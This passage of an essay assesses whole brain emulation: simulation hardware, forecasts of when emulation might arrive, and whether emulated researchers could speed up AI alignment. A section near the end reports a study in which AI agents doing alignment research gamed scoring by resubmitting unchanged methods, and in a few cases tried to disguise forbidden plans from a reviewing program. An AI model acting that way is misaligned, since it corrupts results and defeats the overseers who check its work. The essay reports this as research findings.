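No one has run anything like the detailed model at human scale. Early large simulations covered parts of a brain. *CORTEX* (2024) lists runs with 1.6 to 5 billion neurons for the cortex and one with 68 billion for the human cerebellum. More recent simulations either match the human brain's neuron count or use detailed neurons, but not both.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware |
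|---|---|---|---|
| Human-scale brain, 2024 | 86 billion, simplified | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics chips |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million, detailed | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes of the Fugaku supercomputer |
| Human-scale brain, 2026 | 86 billion, simplified | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer |

The 2024 run by Lu and colleagues reached about 1/120 of real time, according to djbinder. At that speed, an emulated person would take five days to do an hour of thinking. His estimate of real-time emulation on 20,000 chips assumes about 84 times the speed per chip that Lu's team achieved, while simulating more complicated neurons. Newer chips and event-driven software could provide some of that speedup, but nobody has demonstrated it at this scale.

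The mouse run by Kuriyama and colleagues shows how much hardware a detailed simulation needs. It averaged about 62 neurons per node, and at that density a human brain would need 1.4 billion nodes. Better software could presumably pack the neurons far more tightly, but it would have to fit many thousands of times more on each node.

The largest run came in September 2026. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 100 trillion synapses run on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, China. The main phase took a little over 48 minutes of computing, but the paper doesn't give a ratio to real time. The machine sustained 24.4 quadrillion operations a second, about 1% of its theoretical peak, which fits the argument that arithmetic isn't the main obstacle. Messages between processes averaged 357 bytes, but network links work best with packets of several thousand bytes.

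Feng and colleagues found a good way to reduce the time processors spend waiting. In their model, a spike takes about 76 simulation steps on average to travel along a nerve fibre, so their software can send spikes that aren't due yet while the processors continue to calculate. Only urgent spikes delay the next step. An emulation could use the same method, so synchronization may limit speed less than djbinder supposes.

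Feng and colleagues' solution to the memory problem would not carry over to an emulated person, because their model doesn't contain anyone's actual wiring. The team divided the brain into small volumes, used ordinary types of medical brain scan to estimate how strongly each volume connects to the others, and drew the individual synapses at random. A program can recreate a random synapse from a short seed when needed instead of storing it. Together with a more compact index, this reduced memory use to 22% of the original. A real person's synapses came from a lifetime of experience, so a program can't regenerate them from a seed. They must also change as the person learns, whereas the model's synapses are fixed. The team left out plasticity because they thought there was too little biological evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain.

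### Would simpler neurons or special chips help?

In a 2020 report on the brain's computing power, Joseph Carlsmith gave a central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second for matching what the brain can do. Eight H100s could supply that. His estimate is at least 300 times lower than djbinder's requirement, even after all of djbinder's reductions, and it suggests that emulations could one day be very cheap.

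However, Carlsmith estimated the computation needed to do the brain's tasks by any method, while an emulation has to do them the way one particular brain does. Carlsmith's estimate is still plausible for a simple emulation, because 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons need only 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second if the synapses are event-driven. But the synapses still take up memory. By djbinder's count, recording a synapse's location, type and strength takes about 100 bits, so 170 trillion synapses need about 2 petabytes, or over 26,000 chips. Simpler neurons would leave those chips with little arithmetic to do but wouldn't make the machine much smaller.

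Builders could keep idle synapses in ordinary memory, which is cheaper but slower. Each LineShine node has eight times as much ordinary memory as fast memory. Storing idle synapses in ordinary memory would reduce the number of chips needed but worsen the traffic problem, so the approach suits an emulation that runs slowly.

The estimate could also rise. Zanichelli and colleagues note that highly detailed models might need hundreds of compartments per neuron. On djbinder's figures, arithmetic replaces memory as the limiting factor at about 44 compartments per neuron. With 500 compartments per neuron, real-time emulation would take around 230,000 chips for the neurons alone.

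Neuromorphic chips look like a better fit because they are event-driven and many keep memory close to the circuits that use it. Intel's Hala Point, a neuromorphic system at Sandia National Laboratories, supports 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Matching the brain's neuron count would take 75 Hala Points, but matching its synapse count would take about 1,300, which isn't absurd for a large national project. A bigger worry is that these chips suit simple spiking neurons, and Hodgkin–Huxley neurons are hard to adapt to them. If fidelity requires the detailed Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the chips lose much of their advantage.

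### Distilling an emulation

The remaining way to run an emulation on much less hardware is distillation, in which developers train a small neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher. AI companies already do this with language models. For an emulated person, the teacher would be the full emulation, and the student might run on a few chips because it wouldn't store every synapse.

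How long the emulation must run to train the student depends on what the student can learn from. If the brain divides neatly into regions, developers could record all the spikes going into and out of each region and train a replacement for it. The spikes contain an enormous amount of information, so a fairly short run might be enough. If the regions are too interconnected to replace separately, the student has to learn from what the person says and does, which provides far less information per hour.

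djbinder guesses that a student could learn a person's next few seconds of behaviour at a modest cost compared with making the emulation. He is much less confident about how someone's beliefs and memories develop over months or years. To learn that, the student might need examples that last as long, and at $40,000 an hour, each year of example life would cost $350 million in real time. It would also mean putting an emulated person through that year, which raises moral questions of its own.

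Training a student model to imitate an emulation may lose what developers wanted the emulation for, because training rewards the student for matching the emulation's answers on the examples, not for reaching them in the same way. A student that copies only behaviour is therefore a simulation, even if it was trained on data from an emulation, and it may misjudge problems that never came up in training. Replacing one brain region at a time keeps more of the original structure, but small errors in one region would feed into the next, and over weeks they might change how the emulated person learns.

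A team would have to test the cheaper student against the full emulation on long, unfamiliar problems before trusting it, so it would have to pay for the full emulation first. That expense could be worthwhile if thousands of copies of the student then ran for years.

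## Forecasts and surveys: when emulation might arrive

Published forecasts for the first emulated human range from the 2030s to the 2120s. Some of this spread is real disagreement, but much of it arises because forecasters define emulation differently and assume very different amounts of funding.

### Where 2064 comes from

The year that people quote most often is 2064. They sometimes credit it to Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap of 2008, but Sandberg produced it alone, six years later. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, had a computer generate 100,000 imaginary futures. For each one, the program picked at random:

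1. how much biological detail an emulation needs, centred on detailed electrophysiology, which fixes the computing power C that it requires
2. a computing budget B between $1 million and $1 billion
3. a curve M(t) for the computing power that a dollar buys in year t, fitted to historical data and eventually flattening out
4. a year within the next thirty when serious work on scanning begins, and how long the scanning technology and the neuroscience then take.

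Hardware is ready in the first year when

M(t) × B ≥ C

and emulation arrives when the last of the three technologies does:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

Of the simulated futures in which emulation arrived, a quarter had it by 2053, half by 2064 and three quarters by 2080. Only 2.4% had it before 2040. In 20% of all the simulated futures, computers never became powerful enough, so the model's overall chance of an emulation by 2064 is about 40%. Sandberg also assumed that neuroscientists can eventually turn a scan into a working model, because he saw no way to estimate the chance that they can't.

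The result depends heavily on M(t). An older set of data gave a median of 2059, but emulation never arrived in 51% of those futures. Robin Hanson criticized that version in *Computing cost floor soon* because its computing costs approached a permanent floor by about 2040. When Sandberg tried a plain exponential curve, which has no floor, the median moved later, to 2115, because a single exponential fitted to the whole history of computing misses the speed-up after 2000.

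Hardware was the last technology to arrive in 56% of the futures, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Existing AI clusters might already be able to hold a detailed model of a human brain, so hardware now looks like less of an obstacle, which would make the date earlier. But Sandberg also assumed that laboratories would switch to brain-scale scanning at a random time in the thirty years after 2014. Twelve of those years have passed and the switch has hardly begun, which makes the average starting date about six years later.

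Sandberg describes the model as largely a combination of his own guesses, and that seems right. Its most useful lesson may be that the amount of warning people get depends on which requirement is met last. If hardware comes last, people will see working animal emulations years before a human one. If neuroscience comes last, success could come suddenly after decades of apparent failure, when computers are already cheap enough to run many copies.

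### What neuroscientists expect

For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. The respondents were 33 researchers who publish on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain, and 279 people listed in the abstracts of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. The response rates were 12.1% and 7.3% respectively, even though participants received $75 or $20 for completing the survey.

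Most of the questions concerned memory. About 70.5% of participants agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths rather than molecular details. But only 45.6% agreed that someone could in principle read a specific memory, such as a password, from a static snapshot of a brain, even one that included every biomolecule, while 32.1% disagreed. A majority also thought that reading a memory would require the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules, which seems to be in tension with the first answer.

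The researchers then asked about a brain preserved perfectly with aldehydes and deep cooling. The median participant gave a 41% chance that it would hold enough information to decode at least some memories, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so very few people gave an estimate near the median. The median estimate for making a full emulation from such a brain was 40% if recordings came only from other members of the species, and 62% if someone had also recorded from the same animal before it died.

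The survey defined an emulation as a system that copies the original brain's internal causes so closely that nobody could tell the two apart by their behaviour. Participants gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that such an emulation would exist.

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
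| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These figures are medians. The human figure is less precise than it looks, because participants had to choose from a fixed list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150, so someone whose estimate was 2111 would have had to answer 2125.

The survey is good evidence that neuroscientists disagree about what an emulation has to copy, but much weaker evidence about when emulation might arrive. Expertise in synapses doesn't make someone good at predicting budgets, microscopes or AI, and respondents were not told what level of funding to assume. More than 90% of those invited did not reply, although the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for emulation had no special reason to take part. The engram researchers were more sceptical about decoding memories than the conference group (medians of 30% and 50% respectively),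 but there were so few engram researchers that the difference could be chance.

Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation, and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book arguing for the abolition of death, so both have a stake in whether preserved brains keep their memories. This might have affected the choice of questions, but an advocate would have wanted an earlier median than 2125.

### Plans, promises and a crowd

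Schons is much more optimistic. In his essay for Asimov Press, he predicts an accurate model of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, within three to eight years. If that works, he expects a convincing mouse model in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He bases these forecasts on trends and dozens of conversations with experts.

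His estimates are very uncertain. The mouse model could take ten years longer and the human model 20 to 50 years longer, which stretches the human forecast to almost 2100, and either could cost ten times as much. His budget also depends on falling prices, since he estimates that the first human wiring diagram alone would cost around $100 billion with current equipment. He expects that the builders of the first human model will have to combine data from many brains, so the model would be generic and would not suit anyone who wanted to copy a particular trusted researcher.

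Dalrymple's date is earlier but more conditional. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, the host quotes him as saying he had finally seen a concrete plan that "might work to get human uploads before 2040", given unlimited funding. He claimed this was possible but did not give a probability, and nobody has offered unlimited funding.

Eon Systems seems very unlikely to meet its March 2026 promise of a mouse emulation within two years. The American CONNECTS programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete wiring diagram by 2033, so Eon would have to finish about five years before the public programme expects to be ready to map a whole mouse brain. Eon could try to build a model without a complete map, but it is hard to see how that model could emulate any particular mouse.

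The public can also forecast the date on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. By October 2025, 173 people had answered its question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019), and their combined estimate was November 2073. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives only a vague estimate, "likely a few decades away".

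| Forecast | Method | What counts as success | Money assumed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, 2014 | Random scenarios | One human emulation in real time | $1 million to $1 billion for computing | 2064 |
| Dalrymple, 2023 | A technical plan | Human uploads | Unlimited | Perhaps before 2040 |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024 | Survey of neuroscientists | Behaviour indistinguishable from the original's | No set amount | 2125 |
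| Metaculus, October 2025 | Combined public forecasts | A human brain emulated "in full" | No set amount | 2073 |
| Schons, 2026 | Trends and expert conversations | A generic human model | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
| Eon Systems, 2026 | Company promise | A mouse, with no agreed test | No published budget | 2028 |

The median neuroscientist expects a faithful emulation of a worm in about 2045, just before Schons hopes for one of a human. Their different definitions explain part of the gap, because a generic model is easier to make than an indistinguishable copy. But they also seem to disagree about how fast the field can move once it has funding.

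### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

In 2005 the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne and IBM started the Blue Brain Project, which aimed to build detailed models of brain tissue cell by cell. In 2009 the project's founder, Henry Markram, told a TED conference in Oxford that his team could build a human brain in ten years. The European Union then chose his larger plan, the Human Brain Project, as one of its flagship research programmes, which began in 2013 and was supposed to spend about a billion euros over a decade.

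Blue Brain published its best-known result in 2015, a model of about 31,000 neurons from a young rat's cortex. A human brain has nearly three million times as many. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter attacking the Human Brain Project's management and narrow aims. The project replaced its leadership and turned mainly to brain atlases, databases and computing tools for other researchers. When it ended in 2023, it had spent about €600 million, and no one had a working human brain model of the kind Markram had described. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024.

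The Human Brain Project is an imperfect test of Markram's forecast, because it spent less than planned and gave up its original aim. It also built useful tools. But the forecast was wrong by a wide margin, and more money would probably not have made it come true. In 2009 nobody had a complete wiring diagram of any mammal's brain or reliable rules for how synapses change, and both are still missing.

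The computing part of Markram's promise roughly came true. In 2024, five years after his deadline, a simulation by Lu and colleagues matched the brain's neuron count. According to Schons's Asimov Press essay, the run covered about five minutes of brain time, and the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which is far too coarse to show individual cells.

Lisa Thiergart remarked in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* that emulating the worm also seemed to be taking longer than experts had predicted, although she thought low investment was part of the reason.

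Forecasts about scanning have a better record, and some were too pessimistic. MICrONS produced the kind of dataset that Crick dismissed in 1979. Schons's estimate of five years for a mouse connectome, down from the Wellcome Trust's 17, may still prove optimistic, since no one has produced one yet. But it makes sense to discount promises of a working brain emulation much more heavily than promises of a connectome.

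### When AGI might arrive

Whether any of these dates is early enough depends on when AGI arrives. Forecasters disagree about that too, partly because they define AGI differently. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, uses a demanding definition, in which the AI must be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus has two questions, both of which define AGI by a list of tests.

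The RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, discusses a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The survey defines "high-level machine intelligence" as machines that outperform people at every task. "Full automation of labor" also requires employers to use the machines.

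| Forecast | Target | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, which passes a chat test, school mathematics and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, which also passes a tougher chat test and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labor | 2116 |
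| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, 2026 | Better than top professionals at non-physical work | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | The same | 2050 |

The institute's two dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which its median panelist gives an 80% chance. The dates may also be too late, since the institute thinks recent benchmark results show that its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress.

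The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts a series of milestones, including an AI that could replace all the programmers at an AI company. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. METR measures task length by the time a skilled person would need, and in spring 2026 it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. At the estimated rate, seven more doublings from 16 hours would reach a full working year in the second half of 2028. This extrapolation is crude because METR doesn't trust its own measurements above 16 hours. A system that could complete year-long tasks might also still fall short of AGI by other definitions.

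Sarma and colleagues find that AGI forecasts made by several methods have moved earlier in recent years. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a date for high-level machine intelligence that was 13 years earlier than the one they had given a year before. Sarma and colleagues also warn that a change in wording can move the answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, which is a good reason not to put too much weight on any single year in the neuroscientists' survey either.

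### How long after AGI?

If AGI comes first, it could greatly speed up emulation, so the old forecasts would no longer apply. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder estimates the delay between AGI and emulation by asking which steps would still take time if AI did all the thinking.

| Step | Time | Why AI can't skip it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the functional model | 3–12 months | Each batch of laboratory neurons takes 1–3 months to mature, and the work needs two to four batches |
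| Testing on a mouse | 2–4 months | Someone has to scan a real brain, run the model, compare its behaviour and fix the mistakes |
| Scanning a human | 2–4 months | Technicians have to preserve, expand, stain and image the tissue |

The steps come mostly one after another, so they add up to between 7 and 20 months. In the text, djbinder gives about six months as a very optimistic total and considers more than twelve months realistic. But in his opening summary, he says that emulation could arrive "several years" after AGI, and probably not several months after. He doesn't explain the discrepancy, which could matter a great deal to anyone hoping to use emulations while AI is advancing quickly.

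Several years seems more believable. The table assumes superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is available from the first day. If getting from AGI to superintelligence takes a year or two, that time must be added. The table also assumes about $10 billion of equipment. Even on the most optimistic estimate of 16,000 microscope-years, imaging the brain in two to four months would take 48,000 to 96,000 fast microscopes, which factories would need time to build.

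Testing is probably the biggest gap. Checking whether an emulated mouse can remember something for six months takes six months, unless the team can run the emulation faster than real time. That would be easier for a mouse than for a human, and checking for slow drift in an emulated person's judgement could take years. djbinder himself suggests that a careful team might want to emulate a monkey before a human.

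Doing some of the work now might shorten the delay, but djbinder doubts that it would help much. He guesses that all the field's work before AGI would save between half a month and three months, and that an extra $100 million would save about nine days at most. He argues that finding the functional model takes abilities close to AGI, and that AI would quickly redo most of the rest. These estimates look too low if AGI comes late. If Schons is right about a mouse emulation in the 2030s and AGI comes in the 2040s, researchers would already have a functional model and a tested mouse emulation, which could remove most of the first two steps and perhaps a year of delay.

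Metaculus users are far more pessimistic about the delay. As of December 2024, the 49 forecasters who had answered *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* put the chance at 1.5%, with a range from 0.1% to 30%. This doesn't directly contradict djbinder, who estimates how fast a determined and well-funded project could go. The forecasters also had to consider whether anyone would start such a project, whether governments would allow it, and whether a person would volunteer to die for the scan.

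### Could emulation still come first?

Emulation could arrive before AGI if an optimistic date for emulation and a late date for AGI both prove right. Schons's late 2040s is about level with the Forecasting Research Institute's 2047 and 2050. Dalrymple's plan, if it were funded and worked, would produce an emulation years before those dates, but probably still after Metaculus' 2032 date for AGI. Sandberg's 2064 and Metaculus' 2073 for emulation come before only the full automation of labor in 2116, and AI would presumably have transformed the world by then. The neuroscientists' 2125 comes after every AGI date in the table.

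Metaculus users have also forecast whether emulation will produce the first digital intelligence that rivals or surpasses people's. In October 2025, they put the probability at 1% (*Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*). That may be a little low, since the slowest AGI forecasts come from serious people, but a much higher number is hard to defend.

Even the near-tie with Schons's date is less hopeful than it sounds, because his first human model would be generic and copying an individual would come later. The two dates are also linked, since Schons counts on AI to trace neurons. If AI progress stalled enough to delay AGI until 2050, brain mapping might slow too. But the tracing software doesn't need to be anywhere near AGI, so a stall at roughly today's level would delay emulation much less than AGI.

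Spending could also change whether emulation or AGI comes first. djbinder accepts that emulation would come meaningfully sooner if it received the hundreds of billions of dollars that now go to AI, but he doesn't expect anyone to spend that much before AGI. A moratorium on more capable AI would instead delay AGI while brain research continued. On Schons's schedule, a moratorium that began now would have to last more than twenty years. If it began only once AI could do most of the neuroscience, and let researchers keep using that AI, a few years might be enough.

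## Strategic argument: could emulated researchers speed up alignment work?

If slow AI progress or a moratorium gave engineers enough time to build a faithful emulation, the most common proposal is to copy trusted alignment researchers and run the copies quickly. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, the host presented this as an alternative to slowing AI down or making alignment researchers more productive, because uploading would "simply" run them faster. In May 2024, Foresight Institute brought 60 experts to Berkeley to discuss whether emulation and other neurotechnology could help to align AGI.

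### The case for copying researchers

The argument rests on four premises, about skill, speed, numbers and trust.

A faithful copy would have the researcher's skill and values from the first day. Much of that skill is hard to write down, such as the sense that a result is too good to be true, and a recruit may need years to acquire it. Alignment research also suits someone without a body, because it consists mostly of reading, programming, writing and arguing. According to *Digital People FAQ*, a digital person could do most remote work from a simple virtual office.

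An emulated researcher could think faster than the person they were copied from, because their speed would depend on hardware. If AI companies are a few years from building something dangerous, an emulated researcher who experiences five years in one calendar year could finish alignment work that would otherwise come too late.

One scan could also supply many researchers. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* suggests that digital people could copy themselves hundreds of times to try different approaches to a problem, then keep and copy only the most successful version. This could matter for alignment, which might depend on a few unusually talented people, because nobody knows how to train more of them on demand.

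This plan differs from building an AI researcher in its premise about trust. OpenAI's Superalignment project, announced in 2023, aimed to automate alignment research with AI. An emulated person would do the same job, but the dialogue's host thought a mind of human origin could plausibly offer a better guarantee of alignment than a language model. Sandberg's reason was that people roughly understand human minds and can recognise when something is seriously wrong with one. Thiergart added that billions of living people already show how minds with this structure tend to turn out. A particular researcher also has a track record, which a newly trained model lacks.

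The other premises help only if the copy is faithful, because fifty fast copies of a subtly damaged researcher would all make the same mistakes.

### Fifty researchers for a year

Take 50 emulated researchers who run continuously at five times real time, which is djbinder's ceiling in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. Each lives through five years in one calendar year. An emulated brain presumably gets tired and needs sleep, so assume that each of those years contains an ordinary 2,000 hours of work:

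50 × 5 × 2,000 = 500,000 working hours, or 250 researcher-years

At djbinder's central price of $40,000 an hour, running them costs

50 × 8,760 hours × $40,000 ≈ $17.5 billion

This comes to $35,000 for each hour of work. djbinder gives $8,000 an hour at this speed, but that assumes the researcher works whenever the machine is on. Sleep, evenings and weekends take as much computing per hour as work does.

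| Team | Researcher-years in one year | Cost | Cost per working hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 emulated researchers at five times real time | 250 | $17.5 billion | $35,000 |
| The same, without deleting any synapses | 250 | $35 billion | $70,000 |
| 50 emulated researchers at real time | 50 | $17.5 billion | $175,000 |
| 250 hired researchers | 250 | $100 million | $200 |

The last row uses djbinder's figure for a senior knowledge worker. The emulated team in the first row costs 175 times as much for the same number of hours. The true ratio could easily be higher, because memory traffic would probably keep each emulation, running on 20,000 chips, well below fivefold speed. The team would also occupy a million H100-equivalents, or 2.5% of the 40 million that djbinder, relying on the *AI 2027* forecast, expects the world to have at the end of 2026.

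A laboratory could reduce the cost to $8,000 per working hour, still 40 times the cost of a person, by starting a rested copy each morning and deleting it at night. But each copy would have no memory of the previous day's work, which would be a severe handicap in research. The arrangement also raises moral questions.

In the first row, each researcher-year costs $70 million. For that salary, a laboratory could hire almost anyone willing to do the work. Emulation therefore makes sense only for things that hiring can't provide, such as copies of a particular person, or one person's continuous thought at several times the normal speed. These could be valuable because some problems require a researcher to keep a large, half-finished theory in mind for years, and one person working for five years may get further than five people working for a year each.

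Fifty copies of one person start with the same blind spots and would tend to miss the same flaw in an argument, so they are probably worth less than fifty different people of equal ability. A laboratory could avoid this by copying fifty different people, but it would have to destroy fifty brains to do so.

At these prices, developers could hardly afford to consult digital people constantly, which some advocates of emulation hope they will do. These advocates also expect companies to have less reason to build AI once digital people can do the same work, which seems just as unlikely.

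### Waiting for experiments

Faster thinking shortens only the part of a project that consists of thinking. Let p be the share of a project's time that goes on thought and s the factor by which thought speeds up. The whole project then speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a one-year project consists of six months of thought and six months of waiting for training runs, emulated researchers working at five times the speed would finish the thought in 1.2 months, but the training runs would still take six. The project would take 7.2 months, an overall speed-up of 1.67 times. Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law.

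| Share of the project that is thinking | Speed-up with fivefold thought | Speed-up with unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 4.2 | 20 |

In the one-year project, operators could pause the emulated person during the training runs, so they would pay for only 1.2 months of running time, or about $35 million, and get the result 4.8 months early. That is an absurd price for labour, but a government that thought the result might prevent a catastrophe could reasonably pay it. I think this is the best reply to the objection about cost.

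Alignment experiments may get longer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try out alignment methods on small models, and each attempt needed only about 30 minutes of training on one chip. But Chen and colleagues warn that more serious failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably. An emulated researcher running at five times human speed would experience 30 minutes of training as two and a half hours, and a week-long test as five weeks.

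Emulations would also compete with experiments for chips. In one hour, the 20,000 chips needed to run one emulated researcher could instead do about 40,000 half-hour training runs. By comparison, Chen and colleagues tested 1,601 methods in all. A project short of experimental results would nearly always do better to use the chips for more experiments.

Participants in the 2023 dialogue described a similar limit on using AI to speed up uploading research. They identified building equipment, running experiments and working out what was missing as the hardest steps to automate. The host replied that automating everything in between might let researchers reach those steps more often, so that a team that gets stuck on a hard question a few times a week might reach that point a few times a day. The same applies to emulated researchers if the steps in between are mostly thinking.

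Emulated researchers could speed up theoretical work the most, because someone trying to prove a theorem about a learning algorithm may need few or no experiments. Alignment researchers disagree about whether their field mainly lacks theory or experimental results, and those who think it lacks theory have much more reason to want emulated colleagues.

### Competition from AI researchers

The people who first proposed emulated researchers compared them with human researchers, but by 2026 AI agents were a cheaper alternative. Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, to run what they call automated alignment researchers. Each team of five agents worked on one well-known failure, such as deception, giving in to a user's mistaken belief, or obeying a harmful request hidden in a role-play.

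The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, trained a small open model and sent it to a separate evaluator. They then read one another's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours. On each benchmark, the score measured how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

(trained model's score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

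The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. A method that failed to improve one of the benchmarks scored zero overall, so agents couldn't win by perfecting a model on a single test. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

On all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

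The contest favoured the agents. The people had up to eight hours and couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so benefited from luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. But their cost comparison still matters, since an agent used about $4 of computing an hour, excluding the chip for training, and the people received $150 an hour. A laboratory could run an agent for a year for the price of one working hour from an emulated researcher in the first row of the example.

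Another result weakens the case for emulation even more. The team began 30 runs with a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. On problems like these, an experienced researcher's sense of direction, which is a large part of what an emulation would preserve, added no benefit that the study could measure.

The study also included an early trial of AI aligning a more capable AI, which is the job many people have in mind for emulated researchers. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours, the best result was 65% on an automated audit of behaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. The early version had already received some alignment-related training before Sonnet's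 work.

OpenAI claims more broadly in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it has an "automated research intern" that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still choose the priorities and direct the work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) adds that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, long before most forecast dates for a human emulation.

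These systems do best when someone can measure success. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated researchers can be dangerous where success is hard to judge, because human supervisors may not notice their errors. Benchmarks can show whether a model gives in to flattery, but none can yet show whether a far more capable system is hiding what it knows.

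Chen and colleagues also found cheating by the agents in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Mostly an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, but in eight cases it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the reported methods came from these attempts. The true rate could be higher, because Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cheating. Chen and colleagues also warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might.

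This leaves emulated researchers with the work that is hard to check. If nobody can tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, a moderately good researcher who honestly wants the right answer is better than a brilliant one who may not. djbinder replies that biological people with AI tools can do this work too, at a tiny fraction of the price. I find this mostly convincing. Human supervisors may be too slow to follow what thousands of AI agents produce, but a person who thinks five times faster will also fall behind. djbinder estimates that the chips that run one emulated person could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a current frontier model, though he allows that larger models might reduce this to about 200.

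### Would the copy be sane, and stay honest?

Nobody can rely on an emulated researcher's judgement without knowing that it is still the original's. djbinder suspects that uploading might produce someone "effectively drunk or insane". Sandberg was more hopeful. He argued that if a project got close to success, scientists could test whether the emulation's responses have the same internal causes as a biological brain's. He also guessed that being human is the simplest way to imitate a human in many respects.

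That would probably catch an obviously confused copy. It would be much less likely to catch a slight shift in caution or curiosity, and an alignment researcher's value depends on both. Friends and colleagues of the original could help, but they can only judge the copy against what they remember, and the copy's work would soon move on to questions the original never considered.

Copying might even make this problem worse. If a laboratory makes a hundred slightly different copies, tests them, and keeps the ones that seem most reliable, an imperfect test favours copies that are good at passing it. AI developers already have this problem with trained models, and avoiding it was one reason for using a copied person.

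Even a perfect copy might not stay trustworthy. An emulated researcher would know that their employer could pause, copy or delete them, which gives them a strong reason to hide resentment or doubt. They would also be unusually lonely. At fivefold speed, a biological colleague's next-day reply would take five days to arrive, so most of their social life would be with other emulated people. A two-year project would last ten years for them, and people's values can change a great deal in that time even in ordinary surroundings. The original person's track record would therefore become a weaker guide to the copy's trustworthiness as the project went on.

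djbinder doubts that emulations would be more trustworthy than AI in the first place. Developers can inspect a language model's internal states, and by the time anyone builds an emulation they will have spent far more effort on designing, aligning and testing AI systems. This is a fair point, but it overstates the contrast. An emulation's operators could record every spike in the emulated brain. They would lack a good way to interpret the recording, but researchers can't yet read a language model's intentions reliably either.

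Sandberg's point about familiar failures still gives some support to emulation. An ambitious or resentful human is dangerous in ways that institutions have dealt with for centuries, through divided authority, audits and second opinions. Employers of emulated researchers could use the same methods, have copies of different people check one another's work, and forbid the researchers to modify their own minds, at least at first. These measures would work best while emulated people remain about as capable as other people. But they also work on AI systems of limited ability, so emulation has an advantage here only if a human's hidden motives are easier to guess than an AI's.

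### A moratorium long enough to matter

Emulation's late arrival and the competition from better AI would matter much less if governments enforced a halt to more capable AI. djbinder sees no role for emulations if AI development continues freely, and considers a moratorium the best case for investing in them.

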